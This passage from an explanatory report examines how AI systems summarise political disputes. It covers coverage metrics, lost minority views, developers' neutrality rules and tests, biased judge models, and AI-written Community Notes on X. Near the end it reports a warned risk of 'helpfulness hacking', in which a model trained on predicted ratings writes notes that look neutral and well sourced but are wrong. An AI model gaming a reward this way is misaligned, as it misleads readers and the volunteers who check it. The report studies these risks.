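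Deas and McKeown nevertheless concluded that all 11 models struggled to stay faithful to the intended side. They based this on automatic scores, on which every model did far worse than a sentence copied from the source. The comparison is harsh, because a copied sentence can hardly contradict its source. Some of the scores were also consistently higher for summaries of the left, and others for summaries of the right. Deas and McKeown suspect this reflects political bias in the scoring models.

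A follow-up, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, gave the two qualities exact definitions. If a side's articles make *K* key points, and a summary includes *g* of them plus *b* points that the articles don't support, then

coverage = *g* / *K*

faithfulness = *g* / (*g* + *b*)

A summary with four of eight key points and one false point has a coverage of 0.5 and a faithfulness of 0.8. A summary with just one of the eight points and nothing false has a coverage of 0.125 but a perfect faithfulness of 1. Scoring summaries by faithfulness alone therefore rewards saying less, as scoring them by endorsement can.

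To find out which automatic measures to trust, Ri and colleagues built 370 test cases with known scores by combining genuine key points with reversed ones and with points from the opposing side. ROUGE, a traditional measure that counts shared words, had a correlation of 0.47 with true coverage, compared with 0.71 for a language model that graded coverage from 1 to 5.

They then tried to improve the summaries of Llama 3.1 8B. Having copies of the model debate each other, or having the model criticise its own draft, helped only slightly. It worked better to generate nine drafts and keep the one that another model scored highest for coverage and faithfulness. Training the model to prefer its own higher-scoring drafts to its lower-scoring ones improved both qualities further, especially faithfulness.

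The DeepMind systems choose among drafts similarly, but they score each draft by predicted agreement. A developer could combine the two scores. Ri and colleagues measured coverage and faithfulness but not approval, so their results don't show how much endorsement a fuller summary would gain or lose.

### Whose comments disappear

A public consultation is harder to summarise, because a model may have to fit hundreds of opinions into a page. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarise samples of 10 to 300 of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary against it. The researchers trained a judge model on those ratings and used it to score all the other summaries. Scores rose as the models read more opinions, then levelled off at about 100.

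To see whom the summaries served worst, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Separately, they used embeddings to pick out comments that were unlike the rest. The summaries represented both kinds of minority less well:

| Group compared with everyone else | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
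|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose comments were unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers picked people at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The 0.08 gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, is slightly larger than the 0.07 difference between the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models.

The two minorities were almost entirely different people. Those who felt alone in their opinion often wrote tentatively, for example saying that they needed more data before judging tariffs. Those who wrote unusual comments, like the person who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, typically didn't realise it. Summaries can therefore lose people's doubts as well as their rare arguments. A town council that searched only for unusual comments would miss the residents who are unsure about the closure.

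These gaps are based on the judge model's scores, which correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. That is accurate enough to show a pattern across thousands of opinions, but not to decide whether a summary represents a particular resident.

Leaving out a reason that few people care about would barely lower average approval. Suppose 5% of a side care about a reason, and their approval falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the summary leaves it out. The side's average then falls by only 0.015. A survey the size of PARETO could not detect a drop that small for a single answer, so a reward model trained on its ratings would probably not learn to keep such reasons in.

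Some methods lose rare arguments even earlier. In *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence* (2025), van der Meer tested systems that reduce many arguments to a few key points, on two collections of debate arguments and on comments from a Dutch consultation on COVID-19 policy. The systems did worse on arguments that few people had made. The field's standard test data leaves such arguments out, so a system can score well without handling them. The tests used an older version of ChatGPT, and current models may do better, but scores on the standard data wouldn't show whether they still miss rare arguments.

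### Support without substance

Larger groups may increase the pressure to be vague. Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine wrote informative statements for groups of about five, but they warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland ones. In the simple model, if each person accepts a specific proposal with a probability of 0.9, everyone in a group of five accepts it 59% of the time, but everyone in a group of 50 accepts it only 0.5% of the time. A system that protects the least satisfied person would therefore have to write a much weaker statement for the larger group. Maximising average approval avoids this particular problem, because the average doesn't fall as the group grows.

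They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in stages. People could check each stage, which they can't do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But the method could disadvantage small minorities. If one resident in 20 needs to be driven to the door of the pharmacy, about 60% of randomly chosen tables will include no such resident, and most of the others will include only one.

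Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, scored the quality of statements separately from their support. They had 44 students write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic applicants. GPT-4.1 predicted how strongly each of 90 people interviewed earlier by an AI would support each draft. The students revised their drafts to raise the total predicted support, and the most popular proposals earned a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees explain their reasons, while the rest saw only how support was distributed.

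The researchers' scale for specificity runs from 0 to 3. Applied to Harbour Street, it might look like this:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clear position | Harbour Street should work for everyone. |
| 1 | A general direction | Harbour Street should have less traffic. |
| 2 | One specific detail | Harbour Street should close to cars from 8 to 9 on school days. |
| 3 | Several linked details | It should close at those times except to disabled residents, and reopen if traffic on Orchard Road rises by a fifth. |

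A statement also earned up to 2 points for its reasons and 1 for acknowledging other views. With these scores written as *S*, *J* and *P*, the overall quality of a valid statement was

*Q* = (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*) / 3

Both groups of students raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. Quality averaged 0.46 among students who could hear the reasons and 0.35 among those who couldn't, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Equally popular statements can therefore differ in quality, though about 0.09 of that 0.11 difference came from acknowledging other views. Specificity was almost the same in both groups, at 1.68 and 1.57, so the scores are only weak evidence that trying to win support makes people vague.

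In interviews, a student who saw only the numbers described making a statement "as neutral as possible by adding more and more words" to mask its meaning. Another, who had heard the reasons, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better." One student avoided being specific by writing more and the other by writing less, so word count is a poor measure of specificity.

The students may have learned some of this from GPT-4.1. Its predictions matched 82% of the interviewees' stated positions on the original proposals, but judging small revisions is harder. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and found that the predicted support did not reflect it. If the predictor overlooks details, writers will learn that adding them doesn't raise predicted support, even if real people would have welcomed them. Ravi and colleagues could separate the two explanations by writing one proposal at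 four levels of specificity and asking the interviewees themselves to rate each version.

### Ways to keep the detail

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum level of detail. The council could list the main arguments in residents' comments, reject any draft that covers less than 80% of them, and choose the best-endorsed draft from those that remain. The coverage grader that Ri and colleagues tested seems accurate enough for initial screening. Making the list is harder, because the models in *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a discussion. If the list counts the same argument more than once, a draft might have to repeat it to pass. People should check the list before the council uses it to reject drafts.

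For a consensus statement, the minimum could be one concrete measure, or a score of 2 on the scale above. When no such statement wins enough support, the council should report that residents have not agreed on anything specific, which is more useful than a sentence about a safe and pleasant street.

Attribution suits an account of the dispute better than it suits a consensus statement, because "supporters argue" doesn't express common ground. One weakness of attribution is that "opponents say that the pharmacy would close" can be an accurate report even if the pharmacist has said the opposite. Attribution can also make a side look more united than it is, which is why the students in Deas and McKeown's study rated how well each summary conveyed the level of agreement within a side.

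Publishing several statements, as in the slates that Fish and colleagues proposed, lets each group have a specific text. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results, eight answers together covered 0.69 of the viewpoints, while the best single model covered about 0.42, which gives some idea of the possible gain. But few residents would read eight answers, and those who did would still have to work out where the statements conflict.

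A summary can name the exact point of disagreement, often called the crux. Weights & Biases' *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype for Talk to the City, a tool that uses AI to sort comments into topics and claims. For each topic, a language model writes the claim that would divide the participants most evenly and lists who would agree and who would disagree.

This reverses the incentive to be bland, because a claim that everybody accepts is useless as a crux. In information theory, a person's answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when people are evenly split, but only 0.47 bits when 90% would answer yes. Both sides can still endorse a sentence that reports the split, such as "Residents disagree about whether most of the hardware shop's customers come by car."

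But an even split doesn't make a claim important. Residents might divide evenly over whether the street needs more benches without this affecting their views on the closure. The council could test a proposed crux by asking people whether they would change their position on the closure if they were wrong about that claim. A supporter who would want the closure even if most customers drove has another reason for it, such as her children's safety, and the summary should say so.

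The prototype has had only a small trial, on up to ten essays about AI. In one case it assigned a writer to the wrong side because she had quoted an argument she didn't agree with. A council could catch such mistakes by showing each resident where the summary places them before publishing it.

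## Developers' rules and automated tests

Most people who ask an AI about a political dispute get an answer that no panel of people from opposing sides has rated. The answer depends largely on the rules the developer set and the tests it ran before releasing the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish rules for contested issues and use AI models to check how well the answers follow them.

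### What the written rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company wants Claude to have and is the final authority in its training. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its own opinions on hot-button issues to itself. This restraint applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, but where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

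The same passage comes close to Rapoport's rule. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold the position would recognise and endorse. This standard applies to each side's case separately, as in Rogers's scheme for two countries, so opponents don't have to accept the whole text. Anthropic used similar wording in Claude's standing instructions in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company told Claude there to be able to "pass the Ideological Turing Test" when asked to present opposing views.

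In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions from the evidence and to give context on moral questions, such as euthanasia, without taking a stance. The exception was fundamental human rights violations, which the models were to call wrong. Where there were several perspectives, they were to describe the significant ones fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and give the strongest arguments for each. They were to give each position attention in proportion to how widely it was accepted and how well the evidence supported it.

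Sanger's complaint about Wikipedia's reliable sources also applies here. Proportional attention could leave only half a sentence for the Harbour Street residents who cannot walk far. The rule did not require the model to describe a view in a way that the people who hold it would recognise.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as guidance organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Objectivity remains a default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just to please them. Reports on the revision mention no requirement that people who hold a view recognise the description of it as their own.

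In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Political disputes include many hard cases, but he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about such cases.

Written rules are also weak evidence of how a model behaves. The 2025 Spec gave a sample answer on taxing the wealthy, with a paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The balanced answers that did best in the PARETO survey had almost exactly this format, yet GPT-5.4's ordinary replies in that survey leaned further towards liberals than any other model's. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

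### Why companies test for neutrality

Political pressure is one reason. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order covers government purchases, but Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* notes that changes made to satisfy it will probably also reach public products.

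Under the order, developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model. Outsiders can't easily establish intent, and a model can be heavily partisan even if nobody intended it. A company that wants to show its model is neutral therefore needs to measure what the model writes.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic published its test in November 2025, along with the code. AINews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* lists the behaviour the company was aiming for, which includes neutral terminology, factual accuracy and stating the strongest version of each view when asked. The test works like this:

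1. Researchers write two requests on one topic from opposing positions. For Harbour Street, one might ask for an article in favour of the closure and the other for an article against it.
2. The model under test answers each request separately.
3. A second model, the grader, reads both answers and judges whether they are equally thorough, engaged and well argued. This is the even-handedness score.
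4. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, and whether the model refused.

There were 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test. These are the even-handedness scores that Fortune reported:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
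| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Newer models have replaced all five. The grader comes from the same company as Claude and could favour it, but these results show no obvious sign of that, because two competitors scored higher.

Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on about 92% of individual pairs, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic took this as a sign that models grade more consistently than people. That may be true, but graders that agree can still make the same mistake, and some of the disagreement between people may be what a test of political balance should detect.

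Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers that the two models graded differently. Both answers were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude marked such pairs as uneven, while the GPT grader was more lenient. The models had the same instructions but interpreted "even-handed" slightly differently.

A more basic limitation is that the test measures symmetry, so a model can get full marks for even-handedness by writing two equally weak articles about Harbour Street, neither of which mentions the pharmacy or the school run. Nobody asks the opponents, who might find their article embarrassing. The test also relies mostly on requests that take a side, so it provides little evidence of whether a single account of the dispute would satisfy both sides.

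Llama shows how far symmetry and approval can diverge. It scored 23 points below GPT-5 on paired prompts, but in PARETO its ordinary replies got almost the same approval from each side as GPT-5.4's. The comparison is loose because the GPT versions and the requests differ. Still, it would be unwise to substitute either measure for the other.

### OpenAI's bias evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, running from strongly liberal in its wording, through neutral, to strongly conservative. A grader model then gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 for five faults:

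- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one perspective more fully than others when the user didn't ask for that
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

The test's main strength is its range of wording, because loaded questions also lowered approval in PARETO. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral questions and less so on emotionally charged ones, with the most bias on strongly liberal questions. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed any political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, though, so that figure would be tiny even for a model that was often biased on political topics.

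Uneven coverage affects endorsement more directly than the other faults do. An outside grader can detect that opponents of the closure got one sentence and supporters got four, but it is less likely to detect that the opponents' sentence gives a reason few of them hold. Both companies' tests apply the developer's own idea of balance, which people on each side have no chance to reject.

In one OpenAI exercise, participants ranked four possible answers to a prompt by their own preference, and a reasoning model ranked the same four by how well they followed the Model Spec. Comparing the rankings could show where the rules differ from what people want. But OpenAI warns that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, so the ranking depends partly on which model does it. The model had also been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. For political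 disputes, the exercise would be more useful if it reported the gap between the model's ranking and people's rankings separately for each side.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Some researchers think these tests aim for a neutrality that cannot exist. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that every answer takes some position. A moderate view is also a political view, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the case for neutrality depends on values such as tolerance. The paper adds that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden.

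They still think developers should get as close as possible, and they list eight ways to do so. Four concern a single answer, three concern a whole AI system, and one concerns all the systems people use. The examples here apply them to Harbour Street.

| Approximation | Level | What happens when a resident asks about the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answer | The AI declines to discuss it. |
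| Avoidance | Answer | The AI says when the street was built. |
| Reasonable pluralism | Answer | The AI sets out every reasonable view. |
| Output transparency | Answer | The AI takes a side and labels the answer as biased. |
| Uniform neutrality | System | Supporters and opponents get the same answer. |
| Reflective neutrality | System | Each resident gets an answer that matches their own bias. |
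| System transparency | System | The developer publishes the AI's known leanings. |
| Neutrality through diversity | All systems | Residents choose among AIs with different leanings. |

An account of the dispute that both sides endorse combines reasonable pluralism with uniform neutrality, since it contains several views and everyone reads the same text. Fisher and colleagues define reasonable pluralism as an answer that consists of multiple reasonable viewpoints, but their definition doesn't specify who decides whether each viewpoint is stated well. Requiring endorsement from both sides would leave that decision to the people who hold each view.

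Part of their argument about verification also doesn't apply to endorsement, because researchers can survey how each side receives a text without knowing the developer's intentions or the text's effect on the next election. A survey doesn't settle who decides which views are reasonable, and an account that both sides accept may still help the stronger side.

Consensus statements have no obvious place in the table. A specific statement takes a position, though one the group shares, while a vague one is close to avoidance. Fisher and colleagues illustrate avoidance with a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies with the ages of the pupils. They rate avoidance as fair and safe but unclear, which also reasonably describes the two sentences about a safe and pleasant Harbour Street.

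Stray and colleagues' hope for a few widely trusted models conflicts most directly with reflective neutrality and neutrality through diversity. Under either, a parent and the hardware shop owner could each be happy with what they read without ever seeing an accurate version of the other's case. The revised Model Spec also rules out reflective neutrality as a default by telling the model not to guess which perspective a user would enjoy.

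Fisher and colleagues tested the answer-level part of their scheme on several models from 2024 and early 2025, using GPT-4o to label which approximation each answer used. By its labels, 99.3% of GPT-4o's own answers to 3,000 prompts about political opinions were pluralistic, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. The researchers wanted a plain answer on universal human rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time.

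Two people checked a sample of 15 outputs from each set of questions and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 75% of the time, so the labels are too unreliable to support a score as precise as 99.3%. The label also records only that several views were present, so an output could caricature the conservative position and still count as pluralistic.

### Models as stand-ins for raters

The graders in these tests apply a written rubric. A developer who wants endorsement needs a model to predict how people on a particular side would rate a text, which is harder than applying a rubric. The personalised reward model in the Habermas Machine predicted how individuals would rate a text, after training on thousands of ratings.

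The accuracy of such predictions depends on what the model has to predict. GPT-4o did well at predicting which of two abortion statements a person would rate higher, while the judge of public-opinion summaries had a correlation of only about 0.48 with individual ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between their AI judge and people, but they compared whole models, using each model's average over many questions and raters. Averaging cancels out much of the error, so a judge that ranks eight AI systems well can still be bad at choosing between two drafts about Harbour Street.

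Random errors are less worrying than errors that all point the same way, because a judge with a lean will change which text wins. Suppose a judge predicts supporters' approval perfectly but thinks opponents will like every text 0.05 more than they do. These are invented scores for two drafts:

| Draft | Supporters, real | Opponents, real | Supporters, predicted | Opponents, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
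| P | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Q | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

P actually scores equally with both sides and has a higher minimum score than Q. But in the judge's predictions, Q has the more equal scores and the higher minimum, so Q wins under every version of the rule that Stray and colleagues consider. The developer would see predicted scores of 0.72 and 0.71 for Q and have no reason to suspect that it favours the supporters.

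There is evidence that automated judges lean politically. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues found that several publicly available reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. They then trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using data meant to be free of politics. These models also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned more. Some of the automatic scores that Deas and McKeown used also leaned, though not all in the same direction.

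Those reward models rated which text was better in general. A model told to predict a conservative's reaction might do so accurately even if its own ratings leaned liberal. Developers have to check the accuracy of its predictions separately for each side, especially if the model learned from pooled ratings, which is the problem that *PAFO* addresses.

Some researchers go further and have a model answer surveys in place of people. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues gave ChatGPT the characteristics of real American survey participants and asked how warmly each would feel towards various political and social groups. The average answers were close to those in the real survey. But the simulated answers varied too little, the relationships between characteristics and opinions were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results a few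 months later.

Too little variation among simulated people is a particular problem when testing for endorsement. If every simulated opponent of the closure is typical, all of them can endorse a summary that doesn't mention the minibus, and a council would learn how the stereotype of each side reacts.

Simulations of people are more accurate when the AI has richer information about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then used the transcripts to simulate them. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. They were also more evenly accurate across political groups than simulations given only demographic details. But it is easier to simulate people's answers about their own views than their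 judgment of whether a paragraph treats those views fairly. The method also requires a two-hour interview with each resident, who could read the draft instead.

These studies used models that are at least two years old, and current ones may predict people better. Their training data may also include the old surveys, which would make good results on those surveys harder to interpret.

### How to check a judge

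The only convincing way to check the judge is to collect new ratings from people on each side and compare them with its predictions. PARETO's ratings are more useful for building a judge than for testing one, because a recent model could have learned from them already.

The judge should be tested on whole issues that were left out of its training. If it trains on nine questions about gun control and is tested on a tenth, it may only have learned what each side thinks about guns. A council would use it on Harbour Street, an issue that is in nobody's training data. The test answers should also be new, and some should come from the system that the judge will select for or train, because a sample of ordinary answers may not contain the texts that the judge overrates.

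Developers should report results for each side and each type of answer. A crude rule could predict 0.75 for a text arguing the rater's own side, 0.48 for one arguing the other side and 0.68 for a balanced one. It would match PARETO's averages for those three types almost perfectly, but it would give any two balanced drafts the same score, and developers need a rule that can choose between them.

Finding out whether the judge leans toward one side is fairly cheap. Suppose ten people from each side rate each of 100 new answers, spread over many issues. If ratings within a side have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judge's error varies by about 0.1 from answer to answer, these ratings would be enough to estimate the judge's average error for each side to within roughly 0.03. Paying participants at PARETO's higher rate of $3 for reading four answers would cost about $1,500.

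Checking whether the judge can choose between two similar drafts takes many more people. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 0.05 in one side's approval, researchers would need about 565 raters from that side for each draft, or fewer if the same people rated both. They could do this for only a handful of pairs. Checking how the judge treats small groups within a side is harder still. If one opponent in 20 cares about access by minibus, a sample of 565 opponents will include only about 28 who do, so researchers would have to recruit such people deliberately.

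Developers would also have to repeat the check whenever they changed the judge or trained the writing model further. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published test includes such a check. Anthropic's comparison with human graders came closest, but the company asked the graders to apply its rubric, and which side of the issue they were on played no part.

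## Systems in public use: Community Notes and public consultations

The social network X already relies on the kind of rating that the developers' tests leave out. When a post looks misleading, volunteers can write a short note that corrects it or adds context, and other volunteers rate the note. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The programme, Community Notes, began in 2021 and is probably the largest working example of bridging. By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had submitted 133 million ratings, according to the data used in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

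A Community Note typically makes one factual point in a sentence or two and links to a source. It does not state a consensus or describe a dispute. Raters choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and nobody asks them whether the note represents their view. The results still matter for summaries of disputes because these raters know that their ratings determine what the public sees, whereas participants in most of the surveys and experiments had no such power.

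### How X decides which notes to show

If X counted votes, the larger camp would win. Its program instead tries to explain each rating as the sum of several parts:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- *i*ᵤ is how lenient this particular rater is.
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant.
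- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness once the other parts have explained what they can.

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The program starts with no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts the numbers used in its predictions until the predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, a technique called matrix factorisation. People who rate notes alike end up with similar values of *f*ᵤ. In practice these values follow political ideology closely, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning ones above it (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

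The program also penalises large values, with a penalty five times as large on the *i* terms as on the *f* terms. When shared viewpoint and real helpfulness explain a note's support equally well, the program therefore favours the shared-viewpoint explanation. X shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between stay at "needs more ratings". These thresholds appear in *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the system under its original name, and in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

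Suppose, as an invented example, that one camp of raters sits at +0.5 and the other at −0.5, and that *μ* and leniency add up to 0.2 for everybody. Three notes each get 14 "helpful" votes out of 20. Ignoring the penalties, which barely change the result, the program would score them like this:

| Note | Camp at +0.5 | Camp at −0.5 | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
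| B | 14 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The program in effect draws a straight line between the two camps' average ratings. The line's slope is *f*ₙ, and its height at the midpoint, minus the 0.2, is *i*ₙ. X would show note A but not note B, whose votes came mostly from one camp. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which a note that divides people gets a large *f*ₙ and a small *i*ₙ, while a note that both camps like gets a small *f*ₙ and a large *i*ₙ.

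Note C has the same *i*ₙ as note A, because the height halfway along the line is the average of the two camps. X therefore needs another test to exclude note C. According to Truong and colleagues, the basic criterion requires an *i*ₙ above 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and note C fails the second condition.

This rule differs from maximum equal approval. It gives the camps equal weight however many people vote in each, then limits the gap between their average ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the threshold as ensuring high enough predicted ratings from both camps, but in this simplified example a note averaging 0.84 with one camp and 0.37 with the other would still pass. X's full system has further checks that the example leaves out.

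The program also uses only one dimension of disagreement, "to avoid overfitting", although X expects to add more as its data grows. A single dimension suits posts about national politics. In the Harbour Street dispute, though, the left-leaning and right-leaning camps might each contain both cyclists and shopkeepers. A note that favoured the closure could then count as bridging because it got equal support from left and right, even if every opponent of the closure rejected it. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people where they stood on each issue.

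### Merging notes with AI

For many posts, volunteers propose several notes but none gets enough support. Supernotes, which De and colleagues proposed in 2024, is designed to produce one acceptable note from them. A language model writes many candidates that combine information from the proposed notes. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicts how raters with different viewpoints would judge each candidate, and the system keeps the one with the best predicted score. The Habermas Machine selects statements in a similar way, but the training data for Supernotes came from a working platform.

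In an experiment on 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. They also rated Supernotes as more helpful than ordinary AI summaries of the same notes, so choosing a summary by its predicted support seems to make it more helpful than good writing alone does. However, the participants were recruited for the study, and their choices had no effect on X.

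X has since tried a related idea, which it calls collaborative notes, on the live platform. An AI drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. This continues until the note has a stable "helpful" status or two weeks have passed, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). The procedure resembles the one Rogers imagined for his neutral group, except that raters judge a note about a post rather than a description of their own position.

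### AI writers and human writers

Since September 2025, anyone who meets X's conditions has been able to run an AI that proposes notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and volunteers rate them the same way they rate notes by people. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the qualifying process and 19 were actively publishing, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own engineers. The number of helpful notes per day, by people and AI together, rose by 86% in roughly the first year.

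It is harder to say whether AI writes better notes, because the answer depends on which notes are compared:

| Comparison | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| One AI writer and people on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| The same AI writer, counting only raters who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

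R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful, excluding notes that received no verdict. Some of the gap may arise because AI writers can work only on posts that users have already flagged, which may be better suited to notes, whereas people can write about any post.

The other two comparisons come from Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI writer on X. It had to wait for posts to be flagged, so on posts with both human and AI notes, two thirds of the human notes were posted before the AI's. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and the AI notes 22. The program pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, which put the later notes at a disadvantage. When Li and Bakker kept only the raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18. The difference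 in the share of notes rated helpful, in the last row of the table, was not statistically significant.

On the scale from 0 to 1, moderate and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This is the study's most useful result for bridging, because it shows that the AI improved on human writers mostly among raters who were easier to please. Raters described the AI notes as more neutral in language and better sourced, but these qualities apparently mattered less to right-leaning raters. Raters could also see that an AI had written the notes, so the study can't separate dislike of the text from dislike of the author.

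By September 2026, six AI accounts run by X were writing 55% of all the notes that X showed as helpful. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, puts their success rate at about 9% when deleted notes count as failures, which is similar to other leading AI writers and below some of the most prolific human writers. Much of their dominance comes from volume. In June they produced around 240,000 drafts, of which about 3,600, or one in 66, became helpful notes.

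DiResta argues that X set up the programme so that it would no longer decide what was misinformation, but has since taken back much of that power. Volunteers can still reject any note, but they can choose only among the notes that somebody writes, so Blair and Larson's point about agenda control applies here. Miller and colleagues answer that the company's writer uses the same public interface and faces the same limits as any other. They also report that 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal, so people still cover subjects that the AI misses.

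### Training on the community's ratings

Before Community Notes allowed AI writers, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed training them on the ratings. A reward model would predict how various types of raters would judge a draft, and the system would calculate the *i*ₙ that those ratings would produce. Reinforcement learning would reward the writer for raising *i*ₙ, so the reward itself would measure predicted support from people who disagree.

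They also warn that a model rewarded only for its predicted score would converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so they suggest giving some reward for unusual approaches. They also worry about "helpfulness hacking", in which the model learns to write notes that look neutral and well sourced but are wrong. A more capable model could find apparent evidence for almost any claim, and volunteers would have trouble noticing the errors.

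X now runs a model trained along these general lines. Miller and colleagues describe a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, which uses information about what people previously found helpful. It works inside a longer process called the Community Writer:

1. A classifier predicts which flagged posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the system skips many of the others.
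2. The specially trained Grok and an ordinary one research each remaining post and write up to three drafts each, or decline.
3. Several filters, one of them also trained on community data, reject drafts that raters would probably not find helpful or that have weak sources.
4. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute. It can delete a note after as few as three of them if the note looks likely to fail.

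In June 2026 this process produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using 22% of volunteers' ratings. Deleting weak notes early accounts for some of that efficiency. The results cover the whole process, so they don't show what the training contributed, or whether the trained model's notes are blander or less accurate than the ordinary model's. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because X forbids them to use its content to train large general-purpose models.

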